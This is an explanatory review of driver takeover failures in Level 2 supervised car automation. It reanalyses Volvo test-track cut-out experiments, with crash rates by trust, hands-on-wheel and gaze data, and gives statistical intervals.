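# Failure to intervene: how drivers of reliable but imperfect automated cars respond to a conflict ahead

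## What supervised automation asks of the driver

Supervised automation steers, accelerates and brakes a car while the driver must watch the road and remains responsible for the driving. It usually combines adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance to the car in front, with a function that keeps the car in its lane. No such system can handle everything on the road, so the driver has to notice what it misses and steer or brake instead. Failure to intervene means that the driver does this too late or not at all. Drivers can fail to intervene even when they are looking straight ahead. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor et al., 2018) describes test-track experiments in which 21 of 76 drivers (28%), after half an hour in such a car, hit an obstacle in their lane while looking at it.

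### Level 2 and Level 3

Engineers and regulators call this kind of system Level 2. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the current version of the standard from the engineering association SAE International, defines six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (the system drives everywhere), by which parts of the driving the system and the driver each do. Driving here includes steering, controlling speed, watching for objects and events, preparing and carrying out responses to them, and planning manoeuvres. A Level 2 system controls both steering and speed while it is on. It detects and responds to only some objects and events, so the driver must detect and respond to the rest.

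SAE International says the driver must "supervise" the system, which means following what it does, correcting it when it does the wrong thing, and doing whatever it leaves undone. The driver also decides when to switch it on, and must be able to take back the whole task immediately. According to a chart that the education campaign PAVE (2026) distributes, people using a Level 2 system are driving even when their feet are off the pedals and they are not steering. The US road safety agency NHTSA summarizes the driver's role as "You drive, you monitor." The manufacturer assigns the level, which describes the system's design. Reading a phone in a Level 2 car therefore does not make it a Level 3 car, and the person reading is still the driver.

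At Level 3 the system does all of the driving within limits its designers set, and the person in the driver's seat may stop watching, but the car must signal when that person has to take over. SAE International gives the example of a system for motorway traffic jams that reaches a crash scene it cannot get through. The system issues a request to take over and keeps driving for at least several seconds, and the person then steers around the scene. Mercedes-Benz, the first manufacturer to sell such a system, gave drivers ten seconds' warning.

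Level 2 and Level 3 automation differ in who has to notice a problem. A Level 3 user only has to be ready to respond to an alert. SAE International compares this to a fire alarm, which people can respond to without watching it. A Level 2 driver has to watch both the road and the system, and should not wait for an alert, because there may not be one.

Level 3 cars are very rare, and the IEA's *Autonomous vehicles* (2026), a chapter of the International Energy Agency's yearly report on electric cars, reports that Mercedes-Benz dropped its system in early 2026. Level 2 is common, but estimates of its share differ. The market analyst Berg Insight (2025) put it at 28.1% of new cars sold worldwide in 2024, a figure that research papers now cite. The firm's next edition, summarised in Computer Weekly's *Road to higher vehicle automation accelerates*, gives 35.6% for 2025 and forecasts 57.3% for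 2031. The difference between the first two figures may not reflect a year's growth, because the share of cars at Level 1 or above fell from 68.6% to 55.6% between the same editions, which looks more like a change in counting than a real decline. The IEA puts the Level 2 share at around half of new cars in 2025, up from less than 1% ten years earlier.

Most of these systems require hands on the wheel and work mainly on highways. Hands-free versions, which the industry markets as "Level 2+", were fitted to 10% of cars sold in China in 2025 and 6% in the United States. SAE International recognises no level between 2 and 3, and the driver of a Level 2+ car has the same duty to supervise as any other Level 2 driver.

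### Declared limitations, silent failures and take-over requests

A declared limitation is a situation that the system is known not to handle and that the driver has been told about, at least in the manual. *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an object in the lane that the sensors may not detect. Another is a bend that needs more steering force than the system can apply. In both cases the car is working as designed.

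In a silent failure, the system stops working as intended and gives no warning. Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues (2026) staged one in a driving simulator for *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*. Over several drives, the simulated car had responded properly to traffic lights, pedestrians and road signs. It then approached a construction barricade in its lane, with a 10 km/h sign in front of the barricade, and did not slow down or change lanes. The display still showed the automation as active.

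A take-over request is a signal from the car for the driver to resume control. When heavy rain set in, some of the drivers in the same simulator got a request by text message and sound four seconds before the automation switched itself off. A Level 2 car can therefore issue such requests too, but its driver, unlike the driver of a Level 3 car, cannot count on getting one.

Papers in this literature use similar terms for different situations. Nkusi and colleagues use "system limits" to mean limits that the car announces at the time with a take-over request. Pipkorn and colleagues use almost the same words for limits that the driver has learned about beforehand and that the car does not announce. Findings about drivers who received a take-over request therefore do not necessarily apply to drivers who received none.

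A declared limitation and a silent failure can look identical to the driver as they happen. In both cases, the display shows that the automation is on, the car holds its speed, and the obstacle gets closer. Crashes at a declared limitation are harder to explain than crashes after a silent failure, because the driver had the relevant information in advance.

### Three seconds at 70 km/h

A conflict is a situation that ends in a crash unless the driver or the car changes course or speed. An intervention is when the driver steers or brakes to override the automation. The test-track experiments used a conflict called a cut-out, in which the car in front swerves out of the lane and reveals a stationary obstacle that it had blocked from view. Before the swerve, the two cars travel at about the same speed with a steady gap between them.

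Researchers measure the urgency of a conflict by the time to collision, which is the distance to the obstacle divided by the closing speed. For a car travelling at 70 km/h towards a stationary obstacle 58 m away:

- 70 km/h ÷ 3.6 = 19.4 m/s
- 58 m ÷ 19.4 m/s = 3.0 s

The time available depends on the closing speed, not the car's own speed. If the obstacle were a vehicle moving in the same direction at 50 km/h, the closing speed would be only 20 km/h, or 5.6 m/s, and the car would take more than ten seconds to close the same 58 m gap.

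Part of the three seconds is also needed for braking. A driver who brakes hard, at 8 m/s², takes about 24 m to stop from 70 km/h. That leaves 34 m, or 1.8 seconds, to see the obstacle, decide that the car is not going to deal with it, and get a foot onto the pedal. Nkusi and colleagues treat any time to collision below 1.5 seconds as critical.

A Level 2 car can also have automatic emergency braking, which SAE International leaves out of the levels because it acts only for a moment in an emergency. Emergency braking can miss objects too, so the driver may still have to intervene. The interesting case for research is when nothing else intervenes. In the experiments that Pipkorn and colleagues analysed, the car neither braked nor warned the driver.

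### Bainbridge's irony of automation

The worry that good automation makes for bad supervisors is older than automated cars. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, was writing about process plants, with some examples from aircraft flight decks. The psychologist's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Designers automate what they can. They leave the operator to watch the system and to take over when something abnormal happens.
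2. The more reliable the automation, the more rarely the operator has to take over.
3. People cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on something where very little happens.
4. Skills and knowledge fade when people do not use them, and someone who is not controlling a process lacks a detailed, current picture of its state.
5. When a take-over does become necessary, something has probably gone wrong, so the task calls for more skill than usual.
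6. Therefore, the more reliable the automation, the worse prepared the operator is at the moment of need.

Victor and colleagues restate this for cars, saying that as the automation improves, drivers pay less attention to the traffic and the system and become less able to resume control.

The two halves of premise 4 do not apply equally well to driving. The first is loss of skill, which comes from long disuse, and drivers do not forget how to brake during a half-hour drive. Skill loss could become a real problem for people who use automation on most of their journeys for years, but it cannot explain what happened on the test track. The other half applies better. Plant operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. A driver who has not been following the traffic lacks this preparation and may not know whether the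 next lane is free.

Premise 3 is too strong to apply to cars as it stands. Bainbridge took it from laboratory studies of vigilance and concluded that monitoring for unlikely abnormalities is "humanly impossible". Yet 55 of the 76 drivers on the test track avoided the obstacle after 30 minutes of automation. A road also offers more to look at than a steady dial. We can keep only the weaker claim that reliable automation makes late or missing interventions more likely.

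Bainbridge's remarks on timing are arguably more troubling for cars than the main argument. Bainbridge considers manual shut-down usable if the process can be left for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening. Failures that unfold within a few seconds and without warning need a reliable automatic response. If that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, Bainbridge advises against building the process at all. A cut-out at three seconds is plainly one of these fast failures. Steering and braking are highly practised responses, which Bainbridge accepts can gain time, but only in somewhat slower failures.

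The paper also considers making operators keep a written log so that they have to look at the instruments, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Another remedy was to raise the failure rate artificially, which Bainbridge rejected because the operator would then stop trusting the system. Bainbridge did recommend that automatic systems "should fail obviously", but a car does the opposite when it drives on towards an obstacle with its display unchanged.

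The argument accounts for drivers who have stopped watching, have lost the skill or do not know what is going on around them, but not for a driver who sees the obstacle, knows how to brake, and still waits.

### In, on and out of the loop

Human-factors researchers often describe an unprepared supervisor as "out of the loop". The loop is the control loop of engineering, in which a controller senses the state of a system, acts on it and senses the result. The phrase appears in a 1972 patent for automated aircraft control, and flight research in the following years found that pilots whom automation had left out of the loop were slower to detect changes in how the aircraft handled. Writers on cars then used the phrase loosely, some for a driver whose hands are off the wheel and others for one whose mind is elsewhere. In *The “Out-of-the-Loop” concept in automated driving*, Merat, Seppelt and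 colleagues (2019) tried to settle the definition. They were a working group of researchers and manufacturers from Europe, North America and Japan, and found at the outset that they disagreed about what the loop was.

Their definition combines two questions: whether the driver is in physical control of the car, and whether the driver is monitoring the situation.

| | Monitoring | Not monitoring |
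|---|---|---|
| **In physical control** | In the loop | Out of the loop |
| **Not in physical control** | On the loop | Out of the loop |

A driver who daydreams in an ordinary car is out of the loop, despite doing all the steering. "On the loop" describes a driver who watches without controlling, as the makers of hands-free Level 2 cars intend their drivers to do.

Drivers' behaviour does not divide neatly into these states, which Merat and colleagues themselves regard as levels of engagement along a continuum. They take physical control to mean a direct link between what the driver perceives and what the driver does with the wheel and pedals. Resting one's hands on a wheel that the car is turning does not clearly meet that standard. Pipkorn and colleagues treat hands on the wheel as a first sign of physical control, but add that nobody yet knows how forceful or frequent the driver's input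 must also be.

SAE International's definition of monitoring the driving environment includes detecting, recognising and classifying objects, and preparing to respond to them. A driver who is looking at a stationary car and expects the automation to brake for it may have done all of this except prepare to respond. This driver would still pass the gaze checks that UN rules now require in newly approved systems, because their eyes are on the road.

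## The test-track experiments and their crash rates

*Automation Expectation Mismatch*, by Victor and five colleagues at Volvo Cars, tested whether drivers would keep supervising a car that hardly ever makes mistakes, and whether they would step in when it missed something. It reports three experiments with 106 drivers on a test track near Gothenburg, Sweden. Every drive ended with a cut-out after about half an hour. In Experiment 1 the car braked for the obstacle by itself, so its 30 drivers provide evidence about attention but no crash rate. The 28% crash rate comes from the 76 drivers in Experiments 2 and 3, where the car did not respond to the obstacle.

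| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 30 | 16 | 60 |
| Instruction | Short, spoken and written | Two-page manual | 30-minute class |
| Attention reminders | None | Yes | Yes, revised |
| Hands on the wheel | Not allowed | Up to the driver | Required for half |
| Earlier incident | None | Lane drift after 15 minutes | None |
| Obstacle | Balloon car | Garbage bag | Balloon car for half, bag for half |
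| Car's response | Braked | None | None |

Too many things changed between experiments to attribute a difference in their results to any one change. Only the comparisons within Experiment 3 vary one thing at a time.

### The car, the track and the obstacle

Participants sat at the wheel of a Volvo XC90, a large SUV, on a rural road that runs mostly through forest. The only other traffic was a second XC90 ahead, which a robot drove along a recorded path. It went at 70 km/h, slowed to about 50 km/h for some curves, and drove the same way for every participant. The participants' car kept its lane and a constant gap to the car ahead almost perfectly.

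Accounts differ on what controlled the car. Victor and colleagues say that software written for the test drove it, with a backup safety driver on board. Pipkorn (2020), in *The automation effect*, describes a "Wizard-of-Oz" car, in which a person secretly drove using a second steering wheel and pedals in the middle of the back seat, out of the participant's sight. Either way, the participants thought they were supervising an automated system, so the difference probably matters little for how they behaved. But the experiments cannot show how often a real system misses a stationary car, because the researchers had decided in advance that the test car would miss the one in its path.

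Once a lap, about every six minutes, a test leader in the back asked the participants how sleepy they were. In Experiments 2 and 3, the test leader also watched the driver's face on a video screen, timed the glances away from the road, and triggered the attention reminders by hand. Otherwise nobody in the car talked to the participants.

All 106 participants worked for Volvo Cars and had driven at least 5,000 km in the past year. The researchers excluded anyone who developed automated driving, worked as a test driver or had taken part in a similar study. They told participants that the study was about drivers' experience of autonomous driving and explained its full purpose only after the final interview. They then asked participants not to tell their colleagues, who might take part later.

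The obstacle was either a filled garbage bag or a balloon car of the kind that engineers use to test automatic emergency brakes. For Experiments 2 and 3, Pipkorn and colleagues give the following timeline, counting back from the moment the participant's car reached the obstacle:

- **11 seconds (206 m):** The obstacle is visible for the first time, as the car comes through a curve and over a crest.
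- **8 seconds:** The road straightens, and the lead car hides the obstacle again.
- **3.5 seconds:** The lead car begins to swerve.
- **2.5 seconds:** The obstacle is fully visible.

The driver could therefore see the obstacle before the cut-out. Someone who noticed it from the crest had 11 seconds to prepare, although the lead car blocked the view for nearly half of that time.

Victor and colleagues give different figures for two of these points. They put the first sight of the obstacle at 14 seconds, but a car at 70 km/h covers 206 m in 10.6 seconds, so 11 seconds is more plausible. They also put the cut-out about 20 m from the obstacle, while Pipkorn and colleagues put it at 60 m. Both groups report that the participant had about three seconds left at that point. A car at 70 km/h covers 20 m in one second, so 60 m must be the participant's distance from the obstacle.

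The 20 m may well be the lead car's distance from the obstacle when it swerved. Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza (2022), in *It's about time!*, repeated the same cut-out with a two-second gap between the cars, or 39 m at this speed. If the gap was the same in the original experiments, the participant was about 59 m from the obstacle when the lead car was 20 m from it.

### Experiment 1: brief instructions and no reminders

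Experiment 1 was the baseline, in which drivers got little more than a request to supervise the car. The instructions described it as a self-driving car "designed to be capable of driving itself during the whole drive", but participants were still expected to supervise it. They could steer or brake whenever they felt they needed to, and were not allowed to use their phones. The test leaders also told them to keep their hands off the wheel to avoid accidental steering. The balloon car stood fully in the lane for 15 drivers and stuck out 80 cm beyond the right-hand lane marking for the other 15.

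The car started to brake at a time to collision of 2.0 seconds, which at 70 km/h is 39 m. It braked at up to 5.5 m/s², enough to stop in about 34 m, so it stopped just in front of the balloon car.

Six of the 30 drivers (20%) steered away from the obstacle, and two of them also braked. Only one driver took the wheel and steered before the automatic braking began. The balloon car was fully in the lane for four of the six and partly in the lane for the other two, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

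These results don't show that the other 29 would have crashed. The car started braking only about a second after the obstacle came into view. In the later experiments, even the low-trust drivers, none of whom crashed, typically began to steer with 1.9 seconds left before a collision. The Experiment 1 car would have braked before at least half of them had started to steer. Ten of the drivers who did nothing in Experiment 1 said afterwards that they had felt an impulse to brake or steer before the car did.

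The findings about attention are harder to dismiss. Researchers commonly treat two seconds as the longest acceptable glance away from the road. All 30 drivers exceeded it at least once, 11 looked away for more than 8 seconds, and three for more than 18. These figures count closed eyes as looking away. The longest glance, at the centre of the steering wheel, lasted 39.6 seconds. Three drivers reported extreme sleepiness (8 or 9 on a nine-point scale), and one of them slept through the cut-out. After the car stopped, the test leader asked this driver to press the brake, but the driver pressed the accelerator by mistake.

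Victor and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, no driving study had reported this level of inattention before. But the drivers had good reason to relax, because they had heard that the car could manage the whole drive, they were not allowed to touch the wheel, and there was nothing on the road except the car ahead. Experiment 1 is best read as showing what happens when a carmaker oversells its system and does nothing to keep the driver watching the road.

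### Experiment 2: a manual, attention reminders and a lane drift

The 16 drivers in Experiment 2 (14 men and two women) first read a two-page manual about the car's limitations and their own responsibility for safety. It described a "Supervised AD-car" whose sensors were not good enough to let the driver do other things. Drivers had to "supervise the drive continuously, as you would in normal driving", but could choose whether to hold the wheel.

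They also got attention reminders. A silent message appeared on the instrument display after a single glance away of more than 3.4 seconds, or when the driver had looked mostly elsewhere for 12 seconds. If the driver ignored the message, looked away for more than 7 seconds or closed their eyes for more than 3 seconds, the message came with a red icon and the car slowed gently.

Drivers now watched the road more. Nobody looked away for longer than 8 seconds or reported extreme sleepiness. For the median driver, 7.0% of glances away from the road lasted longer than two seconds, down from 11.3% in Experiment 1. Drivers received both the manual and the reminders, so either could have caused most of the change, but a reminder at 3.4 seconds is the more obvious reason that very long glances disappeared.

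After about 15 minutes, the car slowly drifted into the lane on its left. Ten drivers steered it back. The other six (38%) did nothing, and the car returned to its lane by itself after 8 to 18 seconds. Victor and colleagues included the drift to see whether drivers fail only the first time a reliable system goes wrong. If so, the drift should have made the drivers alert by the time they reached the garbage bag 15 minutes later.

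Five of the 16 drivers (31%) hit the bag, so one earlier incident was evidently not enough to make everyone intervene. But the drift did little to show drivers why they should intervene. Being in the wrong lane was not dangerous because there was no oncoming traffic, and drivers who did nothing saw the car correct the drift without them, which could even have taught them to wait.

### Experiment 3: classroom training and hands on the wheel

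In Experiment 3 the researchers tried the strongest combination of measures. All 60 drivers had 30 minutes of training before the drive. Most had it in a classroom one day to two weeks earlier, and six had it with a test leader on the day. The trainers listed the system's limitations and showed videos of risky situations. In one video the system failed to detect an obstacle in the road, as it would in the cut-out, and the trainers explained that the driver then has to brake or steer around it.

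After feedback from Experiment 2, the researchers added a sound to the 3.4-second attention reminder. They also added a third level, a message that the "autopilot" had switched itself off because of inattention, triggered when a driver looked away for 15 seconds or lapsed repeatedly. Half of the drivers also had to keep their hands on the wheel. They got a message after 5 seconds with their hands off the wheel and a sound after 10. Half of each group met the balloon car, standing partly in the lane, and the other half met the garbage bag, making four groups of 15.

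Sixteen of the 60 drivers (27%) crashed. The researchers counted any contact with the obstacle as a crash.

| Experiment | Hands on wheel required | Obstacle | Crashed | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | No | Balloon car | 3 of 15 | 20% | 7–45% |
| 3 | No | Garbage bag | 4 of 15 | 27% | 11–52% |
| 3 | Yes | Balloon car | 5 of 15 | 33% | 15–58% |
| 3 | Yes | Garbage bag | 4 of 15 | 27% | 11–52% |
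| 2 | No | Garbage bag | 5 of 16 | 31% | 14–56% |
| Both | | | 21 of 76 | 28% | 19–39% |

The last column gives Wilson intervals, a standard way to express how uncertain a proportion is when the sample is small. For k crashes among n drivers, with p = k/n and z = 1.96, the two limits are:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For 21 crashes among 76 drivers, the interval is (0.302 ± 0.104) ÷ 1.051, or 19% to 39%. If someone repeated the experiment many times with similar drivers and calculated the interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. The interval accounts only for chance in which drivers took part, not for anything unrealistic about the test.

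Later papers tend to round the result up. For example, Pipkorn and colleagues write that one-third of the drivers crashed, but 21 of 76 did, or about 28%.

Victor and colleagues found no statistically significant differences between the conditions. With 15 drivers in a group, this is weak evidence that the conditions are equivalent. If 3 of 15 drivers crash in one group, at least 10 of 15 must crash in another for Fisher's exact test, which they used, to give a p-value below 0.05, even before correcting for multiple tests. The experiment could have detected a measure that nearly eliminated crashes or made them several times as common, but it had little chance of detecting smaller effects.

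The results also don't show whether the training class helped a little or not at all. Among drivers who encountered the bag and did not have to hold the wheel, 5 of 16 crashed after reading the manual and 4 of 15 crashed after taking the class.

In Experiment 3, eight of 30 drivers hit the garbage bag and eight of 30 hit the balloon car. If drivers had hit the bag because they didn't mind driving over rubbish, they should have hit it much more often than the car.

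### Crash rates by trust

After the cut-out, the drivers rated how far they had trusted the car to handle the situation, from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("completely"). In Experiments 2 and 3, those who had crashed gave an average of 6.24, and those who had not gave 3.84. Pipkorn and colleagues sorted the 76 drivers into high, middle and low trust. The middle group has only four drivers, who presumably chose the midpoint of the scale. Dividing the crashes by the number of drivers in each group gives these rates:

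| Trust rating | Drivers | Crashed | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 46 | 21 | 46% | 32–60% |
| Middle | 4 | 0 | 0% | 0–49% |
| Low | 26 | 0 | 0% | 0–13% |

This is by far the largest difference in the data. If the ratings had nothing to do with crashing, the chance that all 21 crashes would fall among the 46 high-trust drivers, and none among the 26 low-trust drivers, would be about 1 in 110,000, so luck is not a serious explanation. However, the ratings came after the outcome, so we cannot tell from the table alone whether trust caused the crashes.

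Every driver who crashed was a high-trust driver, but most high-trust drivers, 25 of the 46, avoided the obstacle. High-trust drivers made up 61% of all drivers and 45% of those who did not crash. Even if a carmaker could identify every high-trust driver, it would flag more people who were going to intervene than people who were not.

None of the 26 low-trust drivers crashed, but a true crash rate of one in ten would also be compatible with that result. With no crashes, the upper limit of the 95% Wilson interval is z² ÷ (n + z²), which for 26 drivers is 3.84 ÷ 29.84, or 13%. For the middle group, the same formula gives 49%, so four drivers are too few to support a conclusion.

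Some high-trust drivers crashed whether or not they had to keep their hands on the wheel. Among those who did not have to, 3 of 10 hit the balloon car and 9 of 16 hit the bag. Among those who did, 5 of 11 hit the balloon car and 4 of 9 hit the bag.

Drivers in Experiment 1 also reported high trust, averaging 6.07 when the balloon car was fully in the lane and 5.93 when it was partly in the lane. These ratings are not comparable with the later ones, because the Experiment 1 drivers had just watched their car stop for the obstacle.

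### No manual drivers met the cut-out

The experiments had no comparison group that met the cut-out in an ordinary car. Pipkorn explains that without one, we cannot tell whether people crashed because of the automation or because the situation was beyond human ability. Most drivers avoided the obstacle, so the situation was not beyond human ability. But some manual drivers might also hit an obstacle that appears three seconds ahead, and their share would have to be subtracted from the 28% crash rate to find how much the automation added.

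A manual group is difficult to arrange because drivers who control their own speed keep different distances from the car in front, so the obstacle would appear at a different time to collision for each of them. In their 2022 study, Pipkorn and colleagues avoided this by using adaptive cruise control to hold the gap at two seconds while the participants steered. Fifteen drivers encountered the balloon car this way after half an hour on the same track, and none crashed.

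Another 33 drivers in that study first used a system that needed no supervision, and got a take-over request either 9 or 18 seconds before the obstacle. All of them had switched the automation off and had their hands on the wheel before the lead car swerved, and none of them crashed either. But the request had alerted them, so their results cannot show how ordinary drivers respond when an obstacle surprises them.

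The fairest comparison for the 15 cruise-control drivers, none of whom crashed, is with the 30 drivers in Experiment 3 who met the same kind of balloon car, eight of whom hit it. If supervised automation made no difference, the chance that all eight crashes would fall among those 30 drivers is about 3%. This is decent evidence that the automation raised the crash rate, but the size of the increase is very uncertain, because 0 crashes among 15 drivers is compatible with a true rate of up to 20%.

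Caution is also needed because drivers were not randomly assigned to the two studies, which took place some years apart. The later study excluded eight of its 56 participants because of missing data or because they could not keep to the set gap. If any of those eight had trouble with the cut-out, the crash rate of zero overstates how well the drivers did.

Driving simulators allow a true comparison with manual driving. In the simulator experiment *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, drivers made their first relevant manoeuvre later, and with less time to collision, when the automation was on than when they drove manually. This supports the view that supervised automation delays intervention, but it is still unknown how many manual drivers would have hit the balloon car or the bag.

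### Colleagues, soft obstacles and an empty track

Volvo employees are not typical drivers, and it is hard to say whether using them raised or lowered the crash rate. They may trust a Volvo more than other people would, which would raise it, but they may also know more about what cars can and cannot do, which would lower it. The researchers aimed for a balance of men and women, but 56 of the 76 drivers in Experiments 2 and 3 were men.

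The empty track could also have lowered or raised the crash rates. The lane next to the obstacle was always free, so a driver could swerve without checking it first, and some who steered late might have crashed on a busy road. But an empty road gives drivers little reason to stay alert. In real traffic they would have had more to watch, and might have seen the car handle some situations badly.

A more awkward problem is that the participants knew they were in a test. Two test leaders sat behind them, and the balloon car did not look real. Some of the drivers who hit the bag in Experiment 2 said this was a controlled test and hitting the target would probably not have been dangerous. Two of the five said they had actively decided not to intervene. Letting the car hit something soft, in the belief that the researchers have made it safe, is not the same failure as letting it crash on a public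 road.

It is unclear how many of the 21 crashes were like this. The remarks come from Experiment 2, and excluding that experiment barely changes the crash rate, which becomes 16 of 60, or 27%. However, drivers in Experiment 3 may have had the same thought without mentioning it, and reanalysis can't rule that out. Victor and colleagues accept that these limits make it impossible to say precisely whether similar results would appear in everyday driving. Pipkorn and colleagues add that a more realistic test would soon raise ethical problems, because participants might get hurt.

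Several later papers analyse the same drivers. Tivesten, Victor and colleagues (2019), in *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction*, used data from 54 of them to look for behaviour that predicts a crash, and Pipkorn and colleagues used all 76 to time their reactions. These analyses add detail about the original crashes but do not replicate the experiment. The 2022 study repeated the cut-out with new drivers, but none of them was using supervised automation. The 28% crash rate therefore comes only from 76 employees of one company.

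## Eyes on the road and hands on the wheel

The test-track crashes show that drivers who watch the road and hold the wheel do not always intervene when the car misses something. Seven of the 21 drivers who crashed had their hands on the wheel 15 seconds before the impact, and all but one of the 76 drivers looked at the road throughout the last two seconds. Carmakers that check eyes and hands assume that a driver who passes both checks will intervene, because a car can measure where its driver is looking and whether the driver is holding the wheel, but not whether the driver understands that it is time to act.

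### Looking, holding and understanding

Researchers usually measure a driver's visual attention by the direction of gaze. Pipkorn and colleagues counted any glance through the windscreen in the direction of travel as a glance at the road, whether or not the driver was looking at the obstacle. They counted everything else as looking away, including closing the eyes for more than 150 milliseconds. The usual summary figure is percent road centre, the share of time the driver's gaze is on the road ahead.

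Their measure of manual readiness was cruder. They counted a driver as having hands on the wheel from the first video frame in which any part of a hand touched it, so one finger counted as much as a firm grip with both hands. Neither measure covers the feet, although drivers have to move a foot to brake.

Gaze direction does not show what the driver has noticed. *Eye Tracking in Driver Attention Research* notes that eye trackers can objectively measure only where the eyes point. Counting the things drivers look at is not enough to find out what information they take in. People can miss an object in plain view because their attention is elsewhere, which psychologists call inattentional blindness.

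Some of the test-track drivers may have missed the obstacle in this way when it first came into view, before the lead car hid it again. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* reports that ten of the 21 drivers who crashed said they had not noticed it until the lead car swerved, and another was unsure. All eleven had been looking towards it while it was visible. The paper gives no comparable figure for the drivers who avoided the obstacle, so we cannot tell whether missing the first view made a crash more likely. Missing that view also cannot fully explain the crashes, because the obstacle was fully visible for the last 2.5 seconds.

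Pipkorn divides a successful response into three parts: understanding the need to act, preparing to act (for example by putting hands on the wheel), and then steering or braking. A driver who is already holding the wheel has done much of the preparation. Looking at the road lets the driver understand the need to act, but does not guarantee that understanding.

In the simulator experiment *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, automation delayed drivers' manoeuvres but had no consistent effect on how soon they first looked at a hazard. The only significant difference in first looks was for a pedestrian who did not create a conflict, and according to the paper this difference was probably due to chance.

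### From surprise to steering

To find out where the response broke down, Pipkorn and colleagues timed four steps for each driver, counting back from the moment the car hit or passed the obstacle:

1. Surprise is the first video frame in which the driver appears to recognise something unexpected, for example by changing expression or stretching to see further down the road.
2. Hands on wheel is the first frame in which any part of a hand touches the wheel.
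3. Steering is the start of a steering manoeuvre, which the researchers checked against a signal from the steering wheel.
4. Braking is the moment the driver presses the pedal.

Drivers who crashed were generally later to show surprise, put their hands on the wheel and steer. Many never got as far as steering:

| Before reaching the obstacle | Crashed (21 drivers) | Avoided it (55 drivers) |
|---|---|---|
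| Had hands on the wheel | 14 (67%) | 55 (100%) |
| Steered | 11 (52%) | 55 (100%) |
| Braked | 0 | 6 (11%) |

Seven of the drivers who crashed never touched the wheel, three had a hand on it but did not steer, and eleven steered too late.

Late steering describes these crashes more than it explains them, because anyone who steers late enough will hit the obstacle. All 55 drivers who avoided it had begun to steer at least a second before they reached it, which is about how long a swerve takes. Moving a car 2 m sideways at a constant acceleration of 5 m/s² takes √(2 × 2 ÷ 5), or 0.9 seconds, and a real swerve takes slightly longer because the sideways force builds up gradually. Hard braking had to begin 24 m, or 1.2 seconds, before the obstacle, so steering could still work when it was slightly too late to brake. The lead car had also just steered around the obstacle, so it is not surprising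 that few drivers braked.

The timing of surprise may be more informative, because surprise comes before the manoeuvre that decides the outcome. But it is the most subjective of the four measurements. One person coded all the videos, which also showed whether the driver crashed, and knowing the outcome could have influenced their judgement of when the driver first looked surprised.

Comparing the two obstacles in Experiment 3 avoids part of this problem, because the researchers decided which one each driver would meet. The median driver showed surprise 8.5 seconds before reaching the balloon car but only 6.5 seconds before reaching the garbage bag, probably because the car was bigger. Despite the two extra seconds, drivers did not start steering significantly earlier for the car, and eight of 30 drivers hit each obstacle. If late noticing were the main cause of the crashes, fewer drivers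 should have hit the car than the bag. Somewhat more drivers did steer to avoid the car (29 of 30) than the bag (25 of 30).

Among the Experiment 3 drivers who did not have to hold the wheel, the median surprise came 7.6 seconds before the obstacle and the median steering 1.6 seconds before it. The lead car hid the obstacle for most of the six seconds in between, so drivers had nothing to steer around yet and were not hesitating the whole time. The median driver steered about 1.9 seconds after the lead car began to swerve. Still, a driver who had noticed the obstacle early could have used the wait to move a foot to the brake or switch the automation off.

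Once the obstacle first came into view, drivers who went on to crash looked at the road about as much as the others, mostly more than 90% of the time. Just before that, about 70% of the drivers who went on to crash were looking at the road at any moment, compared with 86% of the others.

Some of the drivers who crashed were less attentive. In Experiment 3, six of the 16 drivers who crashed looked away at least once in the last five seconds, compared with three of the 44 who did not crash. A difference this large would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred, so some drivers may have lost time they needed by looking away. However, the other ten drivers who crashed in Experiment 3 and all five in Experiment 2 did not look away in those five seconds, so a gaze check would have found nothing wrong with these 15 drivers when they needed to act.

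### Requiring hands on the wheel

The argument for requiring drivers to hold the wheel is that they can steer sooner. A driver whose hands are in their lap has to reach for the wheel first, and in a three-second conflict even half a second matters. If drivers were late because they had to reach for the wheel, those already holding it should have steered earlier.

The 30 drivers in Experiment 3 who had to hold the wheel did not steer earlier than the 30 who did not have to:

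| Median time before the obstacle | Hands required | Hands not required | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise | 7.46 s | 7.62 s | .85 |
| Steering | 1.31 s | 1.58 s | .53 |

Drivers who had to hold the wheel started steering about a quarter of a second later than those who didn't, when the car was 5 m closer to the obstacle. But the p-value was .53, so a difference at least this large would arise by chance about half the time if the requirement had no effect. Pipkorn and colleagues used the Mann-Whitney U test, which compares every driver in one group with every driver in the other. Their U of 408, out of 30 × 30 = 900 pairs, means that the driver who had to hold the wheel steered first in about 45% of pairs, counting ties as half, compared with the 50% expected if there were no effect.

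The crash counts are less informative than the timings. Nine of the 30 drivers crashed with the requirement and seven of 30 without it. The 95% interval for the difference is:

- Difference: 0.300 − 0.233 = 0.067
- Standard error: √(0.300 × 0.700 ÷ 30 + 0.233 × 0.767 ÷ 30) = 0.114
- Interval: 0.067 ± 1.96 × 0.114 = −0.157 to 0.290

The requirement could therefore have led to anything from 16 fewer crashes per 100 drivers to 29 more. From a crash rate of 23%, 16 fewer would mean preventing about two thirds of the crashes. Pipkorn and colleagues conclude that drivers' response to a stationary object is independent of the requirement, but the data are too weak to support that conclusion. An experiment would need about 150 drivers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a measure that halved the crash rate from 25% to 12.5%.

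Two of the 30 drivers required to hold the wheel did not have their hands on it 13.5 seconds before the obstacle. Seven of the nine who crashed had their hands on the wheel at 15 seconds, so both drivers who had let go seem to have crashed. That leaves 7 crashes among the 28 drivers who were holding the wheel (25%), almost the same rate as the 7 of 30 (23%) without the requirement. This is no longer a fair comparison, because people who ignore an instruction to hold the wheel may differ from other drivers in other ways, but it weakens any suspicion that holding the wheel made crashes more likely.

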